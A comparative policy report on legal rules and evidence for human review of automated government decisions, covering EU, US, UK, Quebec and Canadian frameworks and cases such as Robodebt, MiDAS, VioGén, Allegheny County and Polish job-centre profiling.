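The European remedies are slow. The woman who was refused a loan in the SCHUFA case lost her complaint to the regulator in 2020 and waited until December 2023 for the CJEU's ruling. The Austrian employment service litigated for five years over a system it had already deleted. Member states can also exempt public bodies from GDPR fines, which removes one reason for an agency to settle quickly.

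The strong remedies under Article 22 also don't help a claimant whose file an official properly examined. The Canadian directive has broader coverage and would still apply to the software that helped the official, but the claimant couldn't sue under it.

### The United States: a policy replaced after a year

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10 on federal agencies' use of AI. It set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety and gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt them. President Trump took office in January 2025 and ordered a revision within days. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, about four months after the old practices became mandatory.

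Despite the political change, both memos require training for operators, human oversight and some way for people to have a human review an adverse decision. The new memo merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, which still includes systems that serve as the principal basis for decisions about benefits.

The old memo required agencies to identify the decisions in which AI must not act without additional human oversight. The new memo requires oversight suitable to high-impact uses, but an agency can comply without identifying those decisions.

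The requirement for human review after a decision changed little. The old memo required timely human consideration, where practicable, for people who wanted to contest the AI's effect on them. The new one requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

The biggest loss was the right to opt out of AI. M-24-10 required agencies to let people choose a human alternative where practicable, and to notify them when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. M-25-21 requires neither. A claimant might still have a right to human review but not learn that she had a reason to ask for it.

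Under both memos, each agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice after making a written determination, and had to report the waiver to OMB. Agencies also had to publish summaries of their waivers, which Canada's guide doesn't require for exceptions. Neither memo gave individuals the right to sue an agency for violating it.

The duty to publish annual inventories of government AI, which Cofone cites as an example for Canada, survived the change. Congress had written that duty into a statute in 2022, so OMB could not have removed it by memo. The opt-out had no statutory protection and lasted about a year. This is only one comparison, though, and the new administration may not have wanted to end the inventories anyway.

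### The United Kingdom: a statute replaced in public

Britain kept Article 22 in its own law after leaving the EU. In September 2021 the government consulted on whether to remove it. Two bills introduced in 2022 and 2023 would have rewritten the article, but neither became law. A third attempt became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

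The Act generally permits automated decisions that were previously prohibited, subject to safeguards. The main ban now covers decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, unless there is explicit consent or a legal basis that meets further conditions. A British housing office could send automated refusals based on ordinary income data even if no law specifically authorized it to decide without involving an official.

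The safeguards, however, are clearer than in the EU's text. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* lists the duties in Article 22C. The organization must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties also apply to public bodies, so the British claimant has an express right to human intervention after a refusal, which the EU's Article 22 doesn't give people refused a benefit. But she has lost the requirement that a specific law be in place before the decision.

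Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", but the Act leaves "meaningful" undefined. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's local authorities, explains that human involvement determines whether a decision is solely automated, and that human review is also one of the duties that apply if it is. If the involvement counts as meaningful, the organization owes the claimant none of the Article 22C safeguards.

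Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, a minister, settle this by regulation. Kennedys reads this as a power to supplement the definitions and safeguards, not to diminish them. That is right for the safeguards, but regulations can loosen the definition as well as tighten it, because they may provide that there "is, or is not" meaningful involvement in the cases they describe. They could require an official to read the full file, which would strengthen the rule, or accept a quick look at a summary, which would take many decisions outside it.

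Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, but they can't amend them. So although the British rule is a statute, a minister can change its most contested boundary. Such a change is still more visible than a Canadian exception, because the minister has to publish a draft and win a vote.

On 31 March 2026, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a consultation on new guidance. EPIC, an American privacy organization, objected that the draft covered only an extremely narrow set of decisions, those with no meaningful human involvement. That limit comes from the Act, so the regulator can't remove it through guidance.

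British governments needed three bills to make the change, and opponents had years to organize, which slowed it but didn't prevent it. Britain also had to leave the EU first, because no member state's parliament can repeal Article 22 for its own country. The EU can amend its rules, as it did when it postponed the AI Act's oversight duties, but a newly elected national government can't do so alone.

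### Quebec: a right to address a person

Quebec put a right of this kind into its public-sector privacy statute in 2021, and it took effect in September 2023. Under the statute, as Blakes (2026) describes it, a public body must tell people when it has made a decision about them exclusively by automated processing of their personal information. On request, it must disclose the information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. The person can have the information corrected and must have an opportunity to submit observations to someone capable of reviewing the decision.

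Quebec's law would help the housing claimant because she would learn that software had refused her, see the old income figure, and be able to explain the lost job to an official who could change the result. Article 22 applies only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, but Quebec sets no such threshold. An automated decision to delay her claim by a week would qualify there if it used her personal information.

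The law requires an official who could review the decision to receive the affected person's observations, but it does not specify how thorough that official must be. It also applies only to decisions made exclusively by automated means, so an agency can try to avoid it by adding a clerk to the process. The rule has been in force for only about three years, too short a time to show whether a government would find it hard to remove.

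Alberta's newer Protection of Privacy Act shows that a statute can cover more than fully automated decisions. It requires public bodies to give notice when they will use personal information in automated systems that make decisions, recommendations or predictions. That duty covers a fraud score shown to a clerk, but notice alone doesn't give the claimant a review by a second official.

### What policy does better

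Canada's directive took effect in April 2019 and from the start covered systems that only assist officials. The EU's nearest equivalent, the AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems, won't apply until December 2027. By then, Canadian departments will have had rules for partial automation for more than eight years, even if they were slow to follow them.

Policy is also easier to correct. The 2021 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat scheduled a review every six months, and the 2023 text changed this to every two years. When Bitar and colleagues reviewed the directive, it did not cover the government's internal services, and the 2023 amendments extended it to them without a bill. The 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and increased testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada. Most revisions so far have made the directive stricter,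 so a rule that ministers can change freely doesn't always get weaker.

Statutes carry the opposite risk, because their mistakes are as hard to change as their safeguards. Parliament hasn't substantially updated the Privacy Act since 1983, when departments kept most of their records on paper. If a legislature defined automated decisions too narrowly, it might not revisit the definition for decades.

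Some details also fit poorly in a statute. It would be impractical for Parliament to debate how many points a question on the AIA should be worth, and the right number may change with the technology. A legislature can avoid this problem by putting the right and its enforcement in the statute and leaving the questionnaire to policy. But there are limits to what can be delegated. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government couldn't leave key parts of a system for profiling unemployed people to a minister's regulation.

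A government can adopt policy quickly and revise it regularly. These are good reasons to begin with policy, but weaker reasons to keep the basic right in policy after several years of experience. By now Canada should know whether it wants a person to make the final decision in Level III cases, and a statute could state its choice in a sentence.

### Canada's bill, and its other reform

The Canadian government introduced a privacy bill in 2026 that would not cover its own departments. Bill C-36, tabled on 15 June, is the government's third attempt to overhaul private-sector privacy law, according to Gowling WLG. It would apply to personal information that organizations handle in commercial activities and to some employee information, according to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). Blakes still described it as a proposal in late November.

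The bill covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, if they could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A bank whose employee used a score in refusing a loan would have statutory duties, while a federal department whose official used one in refusing a housing benefit would be subject only to the directive. Cofone warned in May, before the bill appeared, that reforming private-sector law alone would hold companies to stricter rules than the government applies to itself.

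Reform for government departments is at an earlier stage. On 2 April 2026 the minister responsible for the Treasury Board launched a review of the Privacy Act, which will end in a report on possible amendments. Two of the proposals would turn parts of the directive into law. An institution would have to notify people when an automated system helped make a decision that directly affects them and, on request, explain how the system supported the decision and what personal data it used. People who believe the system made a mistake or used wrong or incomplete data could ask for a human review.

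These rights would cover partial automation, which Article 22 and Quebec's law do not. They would also apply to more than 250 institutions instead of about 100. These include the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not cover, so a parent could ask for human review if software wrongly stopped a child benefit. FIPA (2026), a privacy and access-to-information group in British Columbia, supports several of the proposals to move safeguards from policy into law, but warns against using reform as a shortcut to more automated processing without meaningful protection.

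Cofone thinks the proposed review is too narrow, because it focuses on whether the data about one person were accurate. He wants the reviewer to ask whether the system treated the person fairly, and to refer repeated errors affecting the same group for a wider investigation. Correcting the income figure would help the housing claimant, but not other people refused because of the same out-of-date records.

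Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. The Privacy Commissioner could order an institution to write and publish a plan for correcting a breach, but the institution would decide what the plan contained. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) objects that this risks "replacing one non-binding mechanism with another". It wants the power to order compliance as a last resort, and it supports letting people take any privacy complaint to the Federal Court, with damages where appropriate. Without these changes, a department that broke the new law could face little more penalty than it does now for ignoring the directive.

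The proposals would also leave the directive's strongest human-review rule, that a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, as executive policy. They would legislate notice, explanation and review after a decision. Cofone asks Parliament to state that the new right supplements any oversight required before a decision. That would stop a department from using later review to justify dropping the earlier check, but only while the directive requires that check. The Treasury Board could still repeal the requirement without asking Parliament.

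## How often do officials overrule the system in working agencies?

In most of the agencies with published figures, officials rarely overrule the system. Polish job counsellors changed fewer than 1% of the computer's classifications in one early count, and Spanish police accept about 95% of the risk scores in domestic-violence cases. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their tool about a third of the time. These rates don't show whether officials caught the system's mistakes. Allegheny provides the best evidence on that question, because researchers could tell which scores the software had computed wrongly. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, governments removed the reviewers or left them without the means to judge, and agencies wrongly demanded money from very large numbers of people.

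### Job-centre profiling in Poland

From May 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could get. The second profile gave access to the widest range of programmes. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, which was for people the software rated furthest from finding work and excluded them from most programmes.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the profiling in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software used existing records to answer eight of the 24 questions, such as the person's age and time out of work. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the closest answer to each from a preset list. The software converted the answers into points and proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

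Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of all profilings, or about one in 170, according to a 2015 labour ministry document that the two sociologists cite, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. Because the document dates from 2015, it covers only the system's early use. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, also citing early statistics, gives a rate of just under one in 100. Later research put the correction rate below 4%.

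Changing the computer's profile took more work than accepting it. The counsellor had to type in a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a green warning that it registered every change. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

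Override records are more useful when they include reasons, but requiring reasons only from officials who disagree with the system discourages disagreement. An agency could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed.

The override rate also misses some of the counsellors' influence. The 22 listed reasons why someone might struggle to find work didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client whose real problem was that employers wanted a residential address. Others made sure that such clients ended up in the third profile whatever their score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. Clients never saw the answers chosen for them, so they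 couldn't object. Counsellors therefore had discretion, but they didn't always use it to protect clients.

Officials rarely overruled the algorithm, although *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concluded that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had adjusted the formula to fit prior assumptions rather than the results of their analysis. Ministry documents show that the designers aimed to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the other two.

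Many job centres were unhappy with the system. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports a ministry survey that 327 of them answered in March and April 2016. Of these, 44.6% said profiling didn't help them direct support better, and 87.8% thought the types of help permitted for each profile were unsuitable. Much of this criticism concerned the rules attached to the profiles, which a counsellor couldn't change by moving one person to another profile. But the survey shows that staff may accept a system's results almost every time without thinking that the system works.

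### What the Polish tribunal decided

In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the ruling that led to the end of profiling, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that left it to a minister's regulation to specify the data used. The judges delayed the effect by twelve months. They also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile, so the unemployed did not win a second review of their cases. The ruling did not concern the low override rate.

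Poland's Constitutional Tribunal addressed the counsellor's role in a companion decision issued the same day, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018). It told parliament that the law didn't specify whether the computer's result was binding or whether an official could correct it. Only the tools staff used, including a ministry handbook, established that officials could correct the result. The Tribunal considered that a statute had to settle this. It added that the law would need further safeguards if profiling was fully automated, citing Article 22 of the GDPR, which had begun to apply less than two weeks earlier.

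The Polish government's later repeal bill stated that the counsellor made the final decision on the profile. This was formally correct, but a claimant would have had trouble finding the rule in the law or seeing its effect in practice. Parliament abolished profiling from 15 June 2019. Flaszyńska attributes the abolition mainly to the ruling and to an evaluation of the system in job centres. The questionnaire remained as an optional aid, and the ministry kept the formula for its two main scores.

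Poland met the timing test, one of the five tests of a review duty, because counsellors acted before the profile took effect. They also had power over the profile, although the statute didn't guarantee it. Poland mainly failed to give counsellors the means to judge, since a few minutes and a preset list of answers left them little basis for questioning the result.

### Police and prison scores in Spain

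Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, this ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the risk level if they think the danger is greater.

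According to most accounts, police leave the score unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by a Spanish group that audits algorithms, takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. The audit also states that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim because it counts officers rather than scores. The Polish figures show how much the two can differ. The reading that counts scores is more plausible because it matches AlgorithmWatch's account of the same study.

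Officials gave the same figure a decade later, telling the New York Times that police accept the scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's reprint of the newspaper's investigation, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). This could be a new measurement or the old one repeated, but either way it predates the current system. *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics of the VioGén-2* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, says that a second version, VioGén-2, began operating in October 2024 and that a new police protocol would take effect on 1 July 2025. Under *Instrucción no 1 2025 de la SES* (2025), from Spain's Secretary of State for Security, the system should also alert judges and prosecutors to cases that might turn into more serious or lethal violence, which could bring in someone other than the officer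 who accepted the score.

According to the investigation, the interior ministry reported that about 8% of women scored at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, had reported being harmed again. A judicial review covered 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed, and the newspaper found that the system had scored 55 of these women at negligible or low risk.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't show how many mistakes officers should have caught. Some women whose risk was correctly scored as low will still be attacked. If most women receive low scores, many of the deaths may be among them even if the system ranks cases well. The police also protect women with high scores more closely, which may prevent attacks that would have confirmed those scores. Judging the officers would require checking each of the 55 files for evidence of danger that the score had missed.

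Eticas cites earlier research suggesting that officers question the score less when their workload rises. It also notes that Spain's 2015 law on automated administrative action requires safeguards such as auditing only where no person is involved. An officer's involvement therefore keeps VioGén outside that rule even if the officer almost always accepts the score, much as an official's signature can keep a benefit decision outside Article 22. Eticas argues that the law should require independent audits of systems like VioGén anyway. It offered the ministry a free confidential audit, but that audit never took place.

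Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent offence or fail to return from leave. Prison staff can change the result, which informs decisions on leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm in 3.2% of cases. This single press figure is weak evidence without a period and a number of cases. It also doesn't measure how often judges, who have the prisoner's whole file, depart from the tool's result.

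### Why a low rate proves little

Suppose two housing offices each review 10,000 refusals proposed by software. Officials in each office overturn 100, all correctly, so both offices have an override rate of 1%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals the software got wrong | 110 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals that officials overturned | 100 | 100 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 91% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals sent to claimants | 10 | 1,900 |

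The officials in Office A are excellent, while those in Office B miss nearly every error. Nobody could use override rates to tell the two offices apart. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily be better, because officials could be rejecting correct proposals. For example, an official who overturned a third of refusals at random would look much more independent than anyone in Office A.

The missing number is the share of mistakes that officials catch, and calculating it requires knowing which results were wrong. An agency can re-examine a sample of decided cases or slip files with known errors into the ordinary workload. Occasionally a software fault introduces identifiable errors there.

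### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone line for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that reflects how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

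A technical fault caused the tool to compute some scores from wrong inputs, but staff didn't know this at the time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They found that staff had paid attention to the tool, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

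This is much better evidence than an override rate because it separates good scores from bad ones. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and with family records they could look up themselves, so a score that made no sense could stand out. The finding doesn't show that staff caught every faulty score, and it comes from one county and one kind of fault. If the records had been wrong, both the score and the worker's judgment might have been wrong.

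Allegheny's staff also disagreed with the tool often, departing from about one-third of its scores in its first years, according to a 2022 Associated Press report based on research by a Carnegie Mellon University team. Cheng and colleagues (2022), from that team, estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. With the staff's decisions, the gap was 9 points. The county correctly called the comparison hypothetical, because the algorithm had never decided alone, but an agency deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to make this sort of comparison.

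Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they departed from a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on historical data and particular risk factors. This is a sensible objection to a tool that can't account for what has changed in a family, but the transcripts alone can't show whether it was right in a given case. An overall override rate would combine the scores that caseworkers considered with those they ignored.

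Polish counsellors and Allegheny's call staff were both formally allowed to depart from a computer's proposal, but their working conditions were very different. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their circumstances. It identifies four groups of factors that affect whether frontline staff can oversee a system: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. An agency can change most of these, for example by giving staff more time or removing the threat they face for overriding the system.

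### Michigan: fraud findings without a person

Michigan launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to manage its unemployment benefits. The software compared claimants' information with employers' and treated mismatches as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant questions, often through an online account that former claimants no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software could issue a fraud finding by itself. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

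The state later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Charette (2018), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gives the results:

- **Software alone.** Of 40,195 findings, 85% were wrong.
- **Some human involvement.** Of 22,589 findings, 44% were wrong.

An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automated findings.

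The error rate was about half as high where a person had taken part, but the person's involvement may not explain the difference. The state didn't assign cases at random, and staff may have handled different kinds of claims from those the software decided alone. A "wrong" finding means only that the claimant had not committed fraud, and some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake.

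The 44% error rate for findings with human involvement is as important as the 85% rate for automated findings. Nearly 10,000 people were falsely found to have committed fraud even though a member of staff had been involved. All of these cases would have satisfied a law that required only "human involvement". The automated findings failed the first two of the five tests, because an accusation didn't trigger a human check and a person looked at the case only if the claimant protested afterwards. The findings with human involvement passed those two tests, at least formally, but their error rate suggests that they failed the fourth, which requires that the reviewer have the means to judge. Fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended, and an official can't learn that from a mismatch between two records.

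### Australia: the check that Robodebt dropped

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights.

Someone who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have hidden income while claiming benefits, as with the housing agency's formula that divided annual income by twelve. She could be told she owed money even though every report she had made was correct.

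Under the earlier process, a compliance officer investigated the mismatch and could obtain payroll details from the employer. Robodebt dropped this step and left the person under review to find the payslips, sometimes from jobs held years before. This saved so much staff time that the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016. Officers had sometimes averaged incomes under the earlier process too, but they controlled the review and could look for better evidence first.

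In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, which their average income didn't prove. The Commission found that government lawyers had warned about this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

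Robodebt failed the second test because an official normally became involved only after the person objected. It failed the fourth because the agency had stopped collecting the evidence that would have shown whether a debt was real. An official put back at the end of the process would have approved the same unlawful debts if she had only checked that the software had divided the annual income correctly. She would also have needed the payslips and the power to cancel a debt if they were missing.

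### The Netherlands: suspicion without reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authority staff reviewed the applications that a model scored highest for risk of error or fraud. The authority began using the model in 2013. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The reviewers received no information about why the model had selected a file.

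A Dutch reviewer therefore knew that the computer had flagged a family, which was enough to make her suspicious, but not why it had done so. She had nothing specific to check, so she couldn't clear the family by showing that the flag was mistaken. She also couldn't see that foreign nationality had contributed to the family's selection for review. Canada's visa officers don't learn why software sorted an application either, but according to the immigration department, they don't receive the software's analysis at all.

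The model was only one cause of the scandal. The tax authority also pursued whole groups of parents because they used a childminding agency under investigation. Until 2019, the authority and the courts read the law as requiring parents who couldn't prove a small part of their costs to repay the whole year's benefit. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

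The Dutch process would have passed the first test for the selected files, since a high score led to human review. It failed the fourth because reviewers didn't have the reasons for the selection. It also failed the fifth, because without those reasons in the file, a parent or a judge couldn't later learn from it why the authority had selected that parent. The strict reading of the law made it fail the third test as well, on what the reviewer may change. An official who found that a mother had honestly miscounted a few hundred euros of costs could see that taking back the whole year's benefit was unfair, but the official had been told that the law left no choice.

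## Can reviewers catch a machine's errors, and what helps them?

Reviewers catch some of a machine's errors, but in experiments even experienced professionals often accept advice they have the training to recognize as wrong. In laboratory studies, practice on frequent errors with immediate feedback has helped people notice rare ones. Reviewers who decide before they see the machine's proposal rely on it less, even when it is right. Second reviewers and general training on AI have a weaker record than official guidance suggests. Careful review also requires more staff. An agency with 200,000 cases a year needs about four full-time reviewers if they spend two minutes on each case, and about 42 if they spend 20.

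### When professionals follow wrong advice

A wrong suggestion from software can mislead even radiologists who have years of training and can see the same image. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment the EDPS describes, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 45% of those images correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

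Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied two ways officials might misuse a machine's advice. One is automation bias, and the other, which they call selective adherence, is following the advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the affected person's group. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made a personnel decision with the help of a prediction. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

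In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no automation bias either, and no greater tendency to follow predictions that fitted a stereotype. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. The scandal may also have made them more careful about how they answered.

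Automation bias was measured against trust in a human expert, so its absence doesn't show that reviewers catch a program's errors. An official who trusts a mistaken program as much as a mistaken colleague will still refuse the wrong people. Selective adherence is also hard to detect from override rates, because an official might overrule the software often, but mainly for claimants she already sympathizes with.

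The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested whether people filter out discriminatory recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some worked without AI, while others received recommendations from a system built to be fair or one that wasn't. They were equally likely to follow either system, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC unit that ran the study. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, though participants' own biases still affected them.

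An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) stressed instead that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. Both accounts can be true, because people who follow fair and unfair recommendations at the same low rate are not screening out the unfair ones. The study concerned companies rather than public agencies, but it suggests that an agency can reduce discrimination more by fixing a biased system than by adding a reviewer to it. In interviews, participants also tended to put their employer's interests before fairness, which would be a problem in a welfare office under pressure to cut spending.

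### Are a person and a machine better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest pooled comparison. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each experiment, it compares people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. It expresses the differences in standard deviations to average results from very different tasks.

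On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than people alone, by 0.64. The average hides a large difference between two situations:

- Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by about 0.46.
- Where the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by about 0.54.

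One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the machine is wrong, while people who are worse at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as administrative review does.

Despite these results, an agency may have good reason to keep the reviewer even when the software is more accurate on average. A housing agency's software may apply an income limit more reliably than any official, while the official is much better at learning that a claimant has lost her job. The agency could have the official establish the income and the software apply the limit. The experiments measured performance at a task, but legal review also serves other purposes, such as giving the claimant a hearing.

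### Language models and convincing explanations

Most of these experiments predate officials' everyday use of language models, which can argue fluently for a wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong advice from ChatGPT on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, so the training hadn't protected them from the errors.

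That trial was small, and its participants were doctors, not officials. But an official who asks a language model to summarize a claimant's file has a similar problem. She may be worse off than a doctor if she never reads the original documents, because the summary can leave out a letter about a lost job without looking incomplete.

Adding an explanation to the software's recommendation doesn't reliably solve this. The EDPS cites an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The proposed refusal in the housing case could come with this kind of explanation, "income above the limit", which is simple and matches the out-of-date record.

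However, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), also cited by the EDPS, found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. This suggests that an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. In the housing case, "income of €2,400 from a tax record last updated in March" would be more useful than a list of the factors behind the fraud score, because the official could see what to check.

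### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and finds three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official have discretion to depart from its output, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people mostly can't provide.

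He also claims that such policies can do harm. A government can make a doubtful algorithm look acceptable to legislators and courts by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. It then faces fewer questions about whether the algorithm is accurate or appropriate. The audit exemption for the Spanish police's risk scores fits this argument. The official can also take the blame if the system fails. Elish, whose work the EDPS cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

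Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could launch the system only after a democratic body approved it. None of the three regimes requires all of this. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, an agency must describe its oversight but doesn't have to show that reviewers catch errors.

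The EDPS accepts much of the argument. It warns that relying on operators as the last safeguard can legitimize defective systems, and it recommends public evaluation and approval before launch. But it recommends these steps in addition to human oversight.

Laux (2023) offers a different answer, "institutionalised distrust". He agrees that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but argues that democracies have the same problem with officials generally and deal with it through elections, courts and divided powers. His six principles apply this approach to oversight. Agencies would have to justify their systems, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, give each body a narrow mandate, answer to the courts, and test their oversight and publish the results. Laux acknowledges that this wouldn't make AI risk-free. The EDPS adds that the approach may not work where the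 organization's own norms are biased, as the JRC's interviews suggest they can be.

Unlike a reviewer, approval before launch can't catch a fault that appears later, such as the one behind Allegheny County's wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores, which is the sort of evidence Green asks for, and his proposal would allow for a reviewer in such a case. The approval test also applies only to the new system. Officials working without software never had to prove that they decided well, and the Dutch officials who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew would have failed such a test. An approval body should therefore compare a proposed system with the process it would replace.

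### What regulators count as a meaningful review

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has written one of the most detailed official accounts of what makes human review meaningful. It circulated a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, in March 2025 and announced the final version that July. The guidance is organized around people, technology and design, process, and governance.

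In the draft, the AP explains that a reviewer can see that a suspiciously large amount comes from a misplaced comma, or that an address is missing because the person lives at a protected location. She should therefore be able to use information the algorithm doesn't have, and correct the data or contact the person if necessary. An official who can only choose "yes" or "no" may have less freedom than she had before the agency introduced the software. The AP regards a decision as more automated the more the reviewer has to adapt to the algorithm.

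The draft also covers how the screen presents information. A red risk score can suggest fraud before officials have read anything, and what they see first tends to anchor their judgement. The AP cites Green and Chen (2021), an experiment with 2,140 members of the public in which seeing a risk score made people give more weight to risk. An agency could show the score in a neutral colour or put it after the claimant's own account.

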